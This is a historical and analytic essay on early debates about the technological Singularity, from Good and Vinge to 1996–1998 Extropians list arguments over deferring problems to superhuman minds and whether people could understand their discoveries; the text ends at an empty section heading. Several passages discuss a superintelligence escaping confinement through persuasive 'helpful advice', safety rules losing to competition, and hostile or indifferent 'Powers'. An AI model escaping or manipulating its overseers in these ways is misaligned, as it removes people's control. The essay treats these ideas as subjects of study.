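# Does a technological Singularity end human problem-solving or leave the future open? The early debates

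## Where the debate came from and what was in dispute

The technological Singularity is a supposed future point when technology produces intelligence greater than human and the old rules of forecasting fail. Some writers also include a sudden leap in the pace of change, and others a world that no human could understand. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in 1993. For the rest of that decade, members of the Extropians list, a small email forum, argued over what the Singularity would leave for people to do. Some thought that later problems should wait for superhuman minds. Others answered that this view encouraged passivity, and that people could still understand and shape what was coming.

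### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the debate through Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article for his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which appeared to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving smoothly. Near an essential singularity, a complex function tends to no limit and comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. Ulam probably meant the phrase loosely. He mentioned no thinking machines in connection with it and gave no mechanism. Just before it, he reported a different worry of von Neumann's, that civilisation might come to value abstract science less and that "the present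 curiosities in science may cease". The earliest source therefore already describes two possible endings, one in which people lose interest in their problems and another in which human life changes past recognition.

Seven years later, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep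 it under control".

The word "need" in Good's conclusion leaves people free to go on inventing; he claimed that they would no longer have to. "Docile" marks the one problem that the machine does not automatically solve for them. This condition is awkward because the machine must already be obedient before anyone can rely on its advice about keeping it so. Quotations of the passage do not always include the condition. *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2005), ends the quotation before it, while Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it. Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and that one would probably be built before the year 2000. He declined to speculate about the machines that would come after it: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

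Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, combined Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence with Ulam's word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended". He saw four routes. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might wake up together with their users. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

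Only the first of these routes is a pure AI project. Vinge called the alternative intelligence amplification and thought it was probably the easier route, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in human beings. He proposed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, and regarded the Internet as a combined human and machine tool that might reach the Singularity first. If the first superhuman minds are people with better tools, then some humans are still solving problems, though most may have stopped. Vinge saw this difficulty too, and warned in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly revised version of the essay, that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

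Vinge based his case for a sharp break on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tries out solutions in the world, one generation at a time. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such simulations faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from the lower animals, and could create yet more intelligent minds on a shorter timescale. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, were the first to encounter the consequence, as their most careful extrapolations now ran into "an opaque wall across the future". This is thin evidence, and Vinge was candid about that. He wrote that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the event.

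He also distinguished weakly superhuman minds, which are human-equivalent but run very fast, from strongly superhuman minds, which also differ in quality. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He doubted that anyone could confine even a weakly superhuman machine, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers has years, by the prisoner's own clock, to devise "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. He thought building strict rules into the machine would fail too, because rules tight enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Competition also persuaded him that no government could stop the approach of the Singularity, and he wrote that if it can happen, it will.

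Vinge considered human extinction a possible result, yet the essay is less fatalistic than its opening lines. He allowed that the Singularity might never come, in which case hardware would level off and the world would enjoy a golden age that was also "an end of progress". If it did come, people would start it. He compared this to setting off an avalanche, since people would be free to choose the starting conditions but might not be able to tell which choice was right. In the revised version, the best he could hope for was that people would become their own successors and that those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly.

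### The Extropians and the 1998 symposium

The people who took up these questions had gathered around a small magazine. Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, and a friend writing as T. O. Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by an AI researcher who knew several members, gives the print run as fifty copies. "Extropy" was coined as the opposite of entropy and stood for unlimited progress through technology. More and Morrow later founded the Extropy Institute, which ran conferences and the email list; its own information sheet dates the list to 1991. The list was where many people first encountered transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their present limits. The postings varied greatly in quality, as Bostrom recalls, but the best were in some respects well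 ahead of anything in print.

Eric Watt Forste's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* named space development, life extension, artificial intelligence and cryonics among the causes that Extropians favoured. Cryonics is the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Anyone who signs up for it leaves a problem that present science cannot solve to better-equipped successors. The idea of deferral, leaving a problem unsolved now because superhuman minds will solve it later, was therefore not strange to Extropians. But it fit poorly with their other beliefs. More's principles included "self-transformation" and "dynamic optimism", most members were strong libertarians, and the movement prized people who directed their own lives. It was unclear what self-direction would amount to in a world run by other minds. Goertzel found this tension sharpest in the roboticist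 Hans Moravec, a hero of the movement, who told an interviewer in 1993 that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

In November 1996 a young list member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, announced a web essay called "Staring into the Singularity", which opened with an argument about computing speeds that double ever faster once computers do the research. In the announcement, *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) said the essay would drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human", explain why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity, and supply an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The first is a claim about understanding, the second is a claim about foresight, and the third is advice; none follows directly from another. The same post advertised a practical guide to enhancing human intelligence with existing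 technology, so Yudkowsky thought people still had something to do in the meantime. Other members disliked the tone of such hopes, and a thread from the same year was titled "Singularity-worship".

Two years later, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered each of them. Anyone could also join an open discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

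The people invited to comment were a more varied group than those who replied. They included Good, Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, and the biologist Gunther Stent, whose forecast of an end to progress Vinge had discussed in 1993. None of these seven contributed a comment. The thirteen people who did were mostly science-fiction writers and members of the transhumanist circle, so even the sceptics among them took the prospect of superhuman intelligence seriously. Vinge noticed that these critics mainly attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas most people he had spoken to balked at the idea of a machine as intelligent as a human being.

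The participants who matter most to the argument are these:

- Robin Hanson doubted that growth would explode and thought that human beings could understand much about more capable minds.
- Max More expected machines to reach human level, but doubted that a rapid leap beyond it would follow or that the world would change overnight if it did.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky regarded the Singularity as both good and close to inevitable.
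- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association that year, argued that people could predict some things about a world of superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond the best human ones in nearly every intellectual task.
- Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student in Sweden, distinguished several meanings of "singularity" and studied how new technology spreads.
- Michael Nielsen, a physicist, questioned whether superhuman machines would come to dominate human life at all.
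- Damien Sullivan, a list member, doubted that any mind could think thoughts closed to a human being with enough time.
- Alexander Chislenko, a computer scientist who had left the Soviet Union, distrusted forecasts that extend whichever trend is currently the most exciting.
- Hal Finney, a programmer and a regular on the list, wrote no formal comment but took part in the open discussion.

The remaining commentators were the novelists Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, along with Peter McCluskey and Mitchell Porter. McCluskey wanted a less apocalyptic name for the event, and Porter proposed sorting the possible futures by the assumptions on which they differ.

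Vinge weakened his position when questioned. In his reply, he started from the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He denied that anything would become infinite, explaining that "singularity" was a metaphor for the place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. His 1993 image of an opaque wall had implied that the future would be impossible to understand, whereas he now claimed only that it would be harder to understand than past advances such as the steam engine. A critic who refuted the stronger claim in 1998 had therefore not refuted the milder one.

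### Six claims in one phrase

Part of the trouble was that talk of an end to human problem-solving ran at least six claims together:

1. Humans stop doing the solving.
2. Humans cannot follow the solutions, even with an explanation and plenty of time.
3. Nobody can foresee what the world will be like afterwards.
4. Change comes too fast for people to take part in it.
5. The problems run out.
6. The outcome becomes fixed, and nothing that people do later can alter it.

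Vinge's 1993 essay contains something close to the first four claims. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs until only a shrinking elite did truly productive work. He also compared ordinary minds to dogs' minds, wrote of the opaque wall, and thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye". The fifth claim appears too, but Vinge saw progress ending in a future *without* a Singularity. He was divided on the sixth, since he thought the event itself was unavoidable but its character was still open to influence.

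A cure for Alzheimer's disease shows how much the six claims differ. Suppose a machine finds the cure and publishes its reasoning, and neurologists check every step. Hospitals introduce the treatment over ten years, much as everybody expected, while other diseases still kill people and parliaments still argue about who should pay. Humans no longer do the problem-solving for this disease, but none of the other five claims is true. Suppose instead that human chemists test a million compounds and find one that works, but nobody can explain why. People have solved the problem without understanding the solution. Or they might understand the drug perfectly but fail to foresee what happens to pensions, marriages and elections once most people stay mentally sharp to the age of a hundred.

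The other three can each occur separately just as easily. A human laboratory might release a simple, well-understood cure that spread through the population within a week, before any patient or regulator had a say. The change would be too fast for people to take part in, even though no superhuman mind was involved. Problems can also run out slowly and through human effort. Vaccinators eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, and nobody has needed a cure for it since. And a single owner with unbreakable control of the supply could permanently decide who receives the Alzheimer's drug, even if people had discovered it, understood it and foreseen the monopoly.

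In practice, some of the claims make others more likely. If change is very fast, people might not have time to study a solution, even if they are intelligent enough to follow it. But each claim still needs its own argument, and so does the step from curing a single disease to solving every problem.

The opposite hope is that the future stays open, meaning that several outcomes remain possible and human choices still affect which of them comes about. If rival machines fought over the world and any of them could win, many outcomes would be possible, but the future would not be open in this sense because people would have no influence over the result. To steer the future well, people would also need some idea of how their choices will affect events.

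The six claims conflict with an open future, defined this way, to very different degrees. The sixth contradicts it. The first barely conflicts with it, because a client who cannot design a house can still tell the architect what kind of house to build and reject the plans, provided the architect listens. Good's condition of docility in effect requires the machine to accept such direction. Under the third claim, people can still influence the future but cannot steer it toward a chosen outcome, like Vinge's avalanche-starter, who cannot tell one nudge from another. The effect of the fourth depends on timing. Even if events move too fast for anyone to intervene once they have begun, human choices may still matter greatly beforehand, when people decide what to build and with what safeguards. In that case, people who leave a question for superhuman minds also give up the one period in which they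 could have influenced the answer.

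## Whether to leave later problems to superhuman minds

Members of the Extropians list argued most openly about deferring problems to superhuman minds in December 1996. The argument grew out of a discussion of cryonics and what it might cost to revive a frozen patient. On 30 November Yudkowsky answered that it would cost nothing. He wrote that technology good enough to revive a patient could as easily grow a new body as repair the old one, and that revival would in any case come after the Singularity, and "all costs at that point are effectively zero".

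Yudkowsky also tried to win converts that weekend by proposing that the list draft a letter introducing outsiders to the Singularity. Finney (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, quotes him as expecting the idea to spread faster than the rest of Extropian culture because it was smaller and easier to remember. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the word "Extropian" out of the letter where possible, to package the idea and "not the cult phenomenon". Damien Sullivan, who posted as Twirlip of Greymist, replied on 1 December that some members might find the strong version of the Singularity more cultish than extropianism.

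### The thread of December 1996

Anders Sandberg lost patience on the morning of Monday, 2 December. "I HATE THIS SILLY MEME!" he wrote in *Re: Suspended Animation* (Sandberg 1996), a meme being an idea that spreads from mind to mind. He saw no more support for the Singularity than for "the inevitability of the dictatorship of the proletariat", and asked for a well-researched paper if there was one. He also objected to how Yudkowsky had treated the cost of revival. Engineers could roughly estimate what repairing a frozen cell would take, he argued, since it would need a good understanding of medicine and mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that build and mend things molecule by molecule. Nobody could say what a Singularity would take, so by tying revival to it, Yudkowsky had replaced a possible estimate with pure speculation. Sandberg compared the hope that all problems would vanish once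 AI arrived with old pulp stories in which a lone inventor builds the first spaceship in the backyard, when the real one took thousands of engineers, scientists and workers.

Others joined in within hours. In a message quoted in Paul Wakfer's *Re: Suspended Animation* (1996), E. Shaun Russell compared the idea to a doomsayer's slogan, "The ___ is near!", in which either "end" or "singularity" would fit the blank. Eric Watt Forste gave the dispute its name in *Singularity-worship* (1996), where he wrote of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity". He complained that people disagreed about what it was and when it would come, and that even those who agreed on its meaning disagreed about whether it would be good. He also asked how many subscribers were doing any work on free software such as Linux.

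Replies under Forste's heading, *Re: Singularity-worship*, continued until the end of the month. In one of the first, James Rogers, who was writing a free database system for Linux, called the idea "an excuse not to do anything". He thought people should act as though the Singularity would never happen, "if only to get things done".

Two remarks that Yudkowsky quoted that evening put the opposition most sharply. One began "There is no heaven, there will be no Singularity". Its writer added that people could create a wonderful posthuman future, free of many human limits, but that it would take "critical thinking, creativity, and hard work". The other was that the Singularity concept had all the marks of an idea that "can lead to cultishness, and passivity".

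Yudkowsky did not name the writer of either remark. Eight months later he credited the second to Sandberg, but only with an "I believe", and Sandberg's message of 2 December contains neither. Yudkowsky addressed his reply to "my good Lyle and More", which points to Max More and a list member called Lyle. More had certainly written something by 11:22 that morning, Pacific time, when Hal Finney sent a message agreeing with "Max's general point" and wondering whether the Extropian Principles should include something on critical thinking and scepticism. Hanson quoted that message, and a reply by Ken Kittlitz shows when Finney sent it. Finney's wording suggests that More wrote the remark about critical thinking. Forste mentioned that Lyle had been defending Ecclesiastes, the biblical book in which there is nothing new under the sun, and "there will be no Singularity" would suit that position.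 More and Lyle probably wrote the two remarks between them, but the evidence does not establish who wrote which.

Both fit the movement's official outlook. More had posted its creed, *The Extropian Principles* (1996), to the list that July for newer subscribers. *The Politics of Transhumanism* quotes the creed's principle of dynamic optimism as a call for "action-based optimism, shunning both blind faith and stagnant pessimism". An optimist of this kind wants a posthuman future as much as Yudkowsky did, but does not expect anyone else to deliver it. Hanson was delighted with the scepticism on the list and wished he could show it to people who thought Extropians were Californian "airheads".

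### The argument for deferral

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, took the charge of idleness personally. He pointed to his guide to intelligence enhancement and asked his critics what they had done. He then divided the disputed problems into two classes. "Pre-Singularity" problems included the nature of consciousness, intelligence amplification, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, and he had claimed some of these as his own responsibility. "Post-Singularity" problems included whether the Singularity was a good thing, whether the frozen dead could be revived, and whether the Powers (the list's word for superintelligences, taken from Vinge's fiction) would be ethical. He thought people needed answers to the later problems only so far as the answers affected what they did now. Transhumans, beings somewhat beyond present human abilities, would "solve it in seconds," so he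 saw no use in discussing anything that would take place in a world with them in it.

Set out in steps, his argument runs as follows:

1. Superhuman minds will come, provided that people work to create them.
2. Those minds will solve the later problems in almost no time and at almost no cost.
3. Human effort is scarce, so an hour spent on a later problem is an hour lost to creating them.
4. People should therefore work only on getting there, except where a later question affects a present choice.

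People often reason this way. A family that expects a washing machine tomorrow can sensibly leave today's laundry until then. The plan works only if the machine arrives, it can wash those clothes, and nobody needs them clean sooner.

Yudkowsky argued that people should make transhumans as soon as possible and let them handle the rest. Nothing in the four steps implies idleness, and he was baffled that anyone thought otherwise: "how do we get from there to inactivity?" He put intelligence enhancement first in his order of work, because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything as complex as an AI. Nanotechnology came second, then faster computers, which he thought useless to people who could not program them, and AI last.

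His evidence for the second step came from his own experience. While a medicine was dulling his creative abilities, he spent days on a program that kept crashing. It was meant to run Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. After he recovered, he removed the bugs in about fifteen minutes and doubled the program's speed. He asked his readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times. Fifteen minutes divided by three hundred is three seconds, which is consistent with "in seconds".

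But debugging suits the argument unusually well, because everything the programmer needs is already in the computer and the programmer can test a correction at once. Reviving a frozen patient would first require experiments on frozen tissue, which take time however clever the experimenter is. People would also have to agree, or at least stop arguing, about who should be revived first.

Forste made a different objection to the step on 4 December. He suspected that "intelligence" was a cluster of separate skills. When someone asked him to optimise a piece of software, he wrote, he always had to ask which aspect they meant, because improving one part of a complex system nearly always makes another part worse. A mind far better than ours at some tasks might then be no great help with others. Yudkowsky answered that he knew about trade-offs, but that his new desktop computer, a PowerCenter 120,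 still beat his old one, a Plus. That is a fair reply, since one machine can be better than another at practically everything. He also had a theoretical model of how a mind could improve in every area, the "Perceptual Transcend", a step after which everything once merely comprehensible becomes obvious. But a mind could be better than ours at everything and still not solve every problem in seconds, and the argument depends on it doing something close to that.

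The exception in the fourth step is large. Yudkowsky's list of later problems includes whether the Singularity would be good and whether the Powers would be ethical, yet both questions bear directly on whether anyone should hurry to create the Powers. He also answered both himself in the same paragraph, with "Almost certainly" and "of course", instead of leaving them to transhumans. On reviving the frozen dead, he advised readers to "consider the alternative". By Yudkowsky's own rule, a reader who found the first two answers too quick had a reason to work on those questions in 1996.

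### Whether the belief makes people passive

The critics had made two charges, cultishness and passivity. The first does not depend on the second, since members of a cult can be active, and Yudkowsky's reply gave the charge of cultishness some support. He wrote that his critics had never met anything smarter than themselves and so could not appreciate what it was like, and that every argument they might bring against the Singularity came from a "merely human mind". His own arguments also came from a human mind, which he half admitted near the end when he granted that he might be as wrong as they were. But a person who accepted his remark about human minds would have no reason left to listen to objections.

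Whether belief in the Singularity makes people passive is a question of fact, and Peter McCluskey offered his own case as evidence against it on 5 December, in a message that Sandberg quoted. McCluskey found the Singularity one of the most powerful motivators possible. He reasoned that the more sudden the passage to a world dominated by electronic intelligence, the easier it was to imagine that a single person might make the difference between a friendly future and a hostile one. Sandberg replied that McCluskey might be motivated, but guessed that 95 per cent of people would become passive. He argued that personal responsibility is hard, and that people who hear that one individual can change the entire future "get very, very scared". He thought most would probably ask their politicians to make sure it never happened.

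Sandberg presented the figure as only a guess. His example also doesn't fit his conclusion well, because people who press their politicians to forbid something are actively working for a different outcome. McCluskey's enthusiasm doesn't support Yudkowsky's position either. McCluskey was motivated by the thought that the beings who took over might turn out hostile, whereas Yudkowsky had answered the question of their ethics with "of course". Someone who shared Yudkowsky's confidence would lack McCluskey's reason to act.

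McCluskey also admitted that the idea made him more complacent in a few areas, such as cryonics research, though these would not have been at the top of his list anyway. Eugene Leitl replied, "See? The harm's done, already." He warned that growth might level off and delay the Singularity indefinitely, leaving McCluskey to die without a decent method of preservation. He wrote that so few scientists worked on the problem that even one more competent person would make a large difference, and he urged readers to devote their lives to it. In a postscript, he said that he was not doing cryonics research himself and had not signed up to be frozen. Leitl doubted the Singularity and still did neither, so a person's failure to work on cryonics is poor evidence that belief in the Singularity is the cause.

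Yudkowsky himself provided better evidence the following summer. *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (1997) describes a professor he knew, who was working on more efficient chickens. The professor had read "Staring into the Singularity", liked it, and said he might retire, since everything he did was going to become obsolete anyway. Yudkowsky asked whether the work wasn't useful right now, and whether feeding more people wouldn't help bring on the Singularity. The professor agreed and decided not to retire. Yudkowsky conceded that the Singularity "CAN lead to passivity" and asked the list how to present the idea so that this would not happen again.

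A single conversation, retold by one of the two people in it, shows that the effect can occur, but not how often. The professor may have been joking, and he changed his mind after one question. His mistake is still instructive. He accepted the second step, that later minds would do his work far better, and drew a conclusion that is natural for work whose whole value lies in the far future, but chickens feed people in the meantime.

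Yudkowsky offered him two reasons to continue. The first, that the work is useful now, justifies nearly all ordinary work even if a Singularity is coming, including much that Yudkowsky dismissed. The second, that the work brings the Singularity closer, barely justifies poultry science, through a long chain of causes, and excludes much of the medicine for the very old.

The professor's idea of retirement came up again in *The Cult of Kurzweil*, a later discussion on the web forum LessWrong, where a commenter cites the line "The Singularity is my retirement plan" with open distaste. In January 1999 Sandberg was still complaining about "a meme gone bad" and asking for better analyses of the future instead of wishful thinking.

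### Waiting and working in millennial movements

Several people on the list had compared the Singularity with religion, and on 28 December Hara Ra remarked that with "God" in place of "Powers" the thread "becomes theology". James Hughes, who lectured in public policy and directed a transhumanist institute, developed the comparison at length in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012). He wrote about millennialism, the belief in a coming transformation that will remake society and often the human body, and placed the Singularity in a tradition running from biblical prophecy through the Enlightenment.

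Hughes argued that most Singularitarians, his name for people who expect a Singularity, believe the technology leading to it will advance whatever people do, just as most religious millennialists believe prophetic history will unfold regardless. They dismiss the idea that wars, bans, energy crises or plain incompetence could slow it much. On this view, collective effort is unnecessary, and only the small groups of computer scientists who might build the first superintelligence to be friendly have anything important to do. Hughes found it puzzling that believers who feared a catastrophe rarely did more than "contribute a couple of dollars to friendly AI research". He had in mind direct action, even violence, and thought these men didn't take it partly because they had not grown up with guns and saw the computer as their tool of change.

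Yet the believers Hughes himself describes were seldom idle. The early Mormons, expecting the millennium, migrated west to build a new Zion. Seventh-day Adventists took up a strict diet. The Oneida community in New York State, which believed the millennium had already come, gave up marriage and private property and practised arranged breeding to produce more perfect children. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward*, about a future socialist utopia, inspired hundreds of clubs and a national political party. Sandberg's comparison with the dictatorship of the proletariat also supports this, since many Marxists who thought the revolution inevitable spent their lives working for it.

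So whether people wait for a transformation seems to depend more on whether they believe they have a part in it than on whether they are certain it will come. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, one of the largest transhumanist groups when Hughes wrote, teaches that resurrection may be something for people "to perform for each other", which gives its members work to do. Yudkowsky had given himself a task in 1996. McCluskey had one because he thought the outcome could go either way. The chicken professor saw no task for himself until Yudkowsky pointed one out. This would explain how the Singularity could strongly motivate a few members of the list and also, as Sandberg feared, give most other people a reason to sit back.

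The historical evidence for this is lopsided, because movements that built towns and founded parties left records and most people who waited at home did not. Hughes was also involved in the dispute he described, as a member of transhumanism's left wing. He complained that libertarians and Singularitarians had pushed left-wing members off the board of the World Transhumanist Association in 2009, so his account of his opponents' beliefs is more useful than his account of their characters.

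### Which problems can wait

The quarrel started over cryonics, which is a good test of deferral because it involves an early problem, preservation, and a late one, revival. A patient in liquid nitrogen hardly changes in a century, so revival can be left to later minds, and Yudkowsky was probably right that nobody in 1996 had much to contribute to it. But preservation can't be deferred, because no later mind, however intelligent, can restore what freezing has destroyed beyond reconstruction.

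Wakfer made this point forcefully on 7 December. He said there was no proof that anyone frozen by current methods would come back with any mental faculties intact. He thought the idea of the Singularity, like Eric Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation*, before it, had been at best a mixed blessing for cryonics and perhaps harmful on balance. People who trust future technology to repair any damage have little reason to pay for research that would reduce it. Wakfer was collecting pledges for such research, which gave him an interest in the argument but doesn't affect whether it is sound.

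McCluskey responded by asking whether it might be better to give cryonics $2,000 in five years than $1,000 now, if he could double his money in that time by buying semiconductor stocks. Wakfer replied, "Not if 5 years from now you are *dead*".

They disagreed about whether to give $1,000 now or $2,000 in five years. If each dollar adds the same small unit to the donor's own chance of a good preservation, whenever he gives it, giving now is worth 1,000 units. Waiting is worth 2,000 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that he dies within the five years, because the money comes too late if he is already dead. Waiting is therefore better whenever *p* is below one half. For a healthy man of working age *p* is a few per cent, and Wakfer conceded that McCluskey was right "statistically".

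But a dollar given early may achieve more than a dollar given late, because research takes years and later researchers build on the results. If *p* is 3 per cent, giving at once is the better choice if an early dollar achieves more than about 1.94 times as much as a late one. That is quite possible in a field as small and as little explored as the one Leitl and Wakfer described. Wakfer refused to do sums of this kind. He regarded the money as insurance against the ultimate catastrophe, and thought the decision should not depend on how likely the catastrophe was. McCluskey rightly replied on 13 December that one could imagine conditions under which either strategy would turn out to be a mistake. Even when a loss would be permanent, whether people should act at once also depends on how likely the loss is and how much more they could do about it later.

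Some dangers come before any superhuman mind exists to help with them. Yudkowsky accepted this for at least one danger, nanotechnology, which he wrote would turn the Earth into "gray goo", a mass of self-copying machines that had consumed everything else. He hoped that people with enhanced intelligence would be able to handle it. But his list of early problems included only technologies, and left out who would control them and what governments might do to one another before superhuman minds arrived.

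In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse returned to the subject in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They consider a period in which AI does so much research that a century of technological progress takes only a few years. They expect people to face a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, the resources of outer space, and digital beings whose interests might deserve moral consideration. They argue that people cannot always leave these challenges to later AI systems, so preparation has to cover more than making sure the systems do what their makers intend.

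Their examples show that whether a problem can be left to superhuman minds depends on when it must be decided and whether competent help will have arrived by then. Sorting problems by the period they belong to, as Yudkowsky did, misses this. If the first country or company to reach other planets can keep them, their ownership is decided on the day it arrives, even if that is after the Singularity. An agreement to share them might be easiest to reach beforehand, while nobody knows who will get there first. Autocracy raises the same difficulty in a worse form, because a ruler who has used early AI to seize permanent power may later own a superintelligence capable of excellent advice on constitutional government and never seek that advice. By contrast, a proof in pure mathematics or the best design for a telescope can usually wait for a better mind without much loss.

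Yudkowsky's four steps concern what superhuman minds could do, but he also had to assume that they would do it for us. Sullivan, writing as Twirlip of Greymist, questioned this assumption on 3 December. He said his life would matter no less to him once there were Powers, but asked what it would be worth to them: "My meaning of a chicken's life is to feed me." Yudkowsky was confident that Powers would be ethical, because a sufficiently intelligent mind would question all its goals. He added that if human lives proved to have no objective meaning, he did not care what became of them, to which Sullivan replied, "I care".

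In his reply to Forste, Yudkowsky had distinguished smartness, the ability to solve a problem, from ethics, which concerns which problem to solve. This distinction makes Sullivan's doubt serious, because a Power might be able to revive every frozen patient in three seconds but choose to spend that time on something else. In Yudkowsky's favor, if helping really takes almost no effort, even very slight goodwill is enough to secure it. But an indifferent Power would have no reason to help, and a hostile one would use the same abilities against us.

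In 1996 Yudkowsky listed the ethics of the Powers among the problems that could wait. His later work suggests he changed his mind. By 2012, according to Hughes, he headed the largest Singularitarian organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose main project was to build a friendly AI. Even with a friendly AI, people who hand over a problem would still want to know whether the answer serves their purpose, and they would have to follow at least part of it to judge that.

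## Whether people could understand what superhuman minds discover

On 29 November 1996, a few days before the quarrel over cryonics, Damien Sullivan wrote to the list that he had seen no reason to believe in the "utter incomprehensibility" that Yudkowsky had claimed for superhuman minds. Both men expected such minds to discover things that people could not, but they disagreed about whether people could understand those discoveries afterwards, given a patient explanation and as much time as they needed.

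### Four grades of smartness

Yudkowsky's essay contained a definition of smartness, which Yudkowsky quoted to the list on 3 December. It sorts ideas into four grades by how hard they are for a particular mind. The number 8,051, which is the product of two primes, can illustrate all four:

- *Obvious*: the mind sees it at once. Anyone can see that 8,051 is odd.
- *Obvious in retrospect*: the mind may miss it, but accepts it immediately once somebody points it out. 8,051 is 8,100 minus 49, or 90² − 7², so it equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), which is 83 × 97.
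- *Inventable*: the mind can work it out unaided. A patient schoolchild could think of dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn until one goes in exactly.
- *Comprehensible*: the mind can follow it when somebody explains it. With a good teacher, a mathematics student can follow the methods that computers use to factor numbers of a hundred digits, though very few students would have invented them.

Yudkowsky explained the grades in terms of "semantic primitives", the ideas a mind treats as simple and builds larger structures from. A child learning to read combines letters into words, while a practised reader sees each word as one thing and combines words instead. In a Perceptual Transcend, this change would happen across a whole mind, with the structures of one generation becoming the primitives of the next. Everything once inventable would become obvious, and everything once comprehensible would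 become at least obvious in retrospect. The factors of 8,051 would be as plain as the fact that it is odd. Yudkowsky wrote that such a mind could perceive the whole of human knowledge "in a single flash of experience", as people take in a picture.

He thought this would be fairly easy to engineer with enough computing power, but was less sure that it would lead to new kinds of thought. If it did not, he supposed that someone could still make a Power by arranging the new primitives in the old ways. He also acknowledged a worst case, in which machines automate all progress with "no conscious creativity being involved". Nobody would then be having superhuman ideas for people to understand. His remedy was "we can always go back to being mortal", which assumes that somebody would still be able to choose this.

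Eric Watt Forste complained that Yudkowsky called his definition a measure but had proposed no way of measuring anything. Yudkowsky suggested the SAT, the American college entrance test, for the ability to trace single causal links, and perhaps Rubik's Cube for the ability to handle visual ideas. He said he did not know why the SAT should work, and that he had invented the Perceptual Transcend in "maybe thirty seconds". His terms were not a tested theory of intelligence, but they were useful, particularly to his opponent, Sullivan, who thanked him because they let him say exactly what he believed. Sullivan thought future minds might invent things that people could not invent in any practical time, but that people could still understand the results, at least in theory.

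### Finding an answer and checking it

Yudkowsky compared the difference between what a mind can invent and what it can understand to the difference between P and NP, two classes of problem in computer science. A computer can solve a problem in P in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem in NP, it can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one takes much longer. In 1996, most computer scientists believed that the two classes differ, but nobody had proved it.

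Finding a number's factors can be much harder than checking them. Someone who looks for the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn needs 23 divisions to reach 83, while checking that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication. If the number is instead the product of two twenty-digit primes, there are more than 200 million billion smaller primes to try first, and at one division a second the search would last over seven billion years. Multiplying the two factors by hand takes about 400 small multiplications and a lot of adding, which a careful person could finish in an afternoon. Better factoring methods are much faster, and a computer needs only seconds for a number of this size, but with larger numbers finding the factors again takes far longer than checking them.

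The comparison supports Sullivan. A person who could not find the factors before the Sun burned out can still confirm them within a day. If all superhuman discoveries were like this, people could check every one.

Some truths, however, have no short check. To prove that White can force a win from some chess position, a Power might have to answer every possible defence, and the list could be too long for anyone to read. Checking a result also doesn't always bring understanding. Someone who has multiplied 83 by 97 knows all there is to know about why 8,051 has those factors, but someone who has checked every line of a long proof may be certain that the theorem is true without knowing why, or how anyone thought of the proof.

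### Sullivan's argument from universal machines

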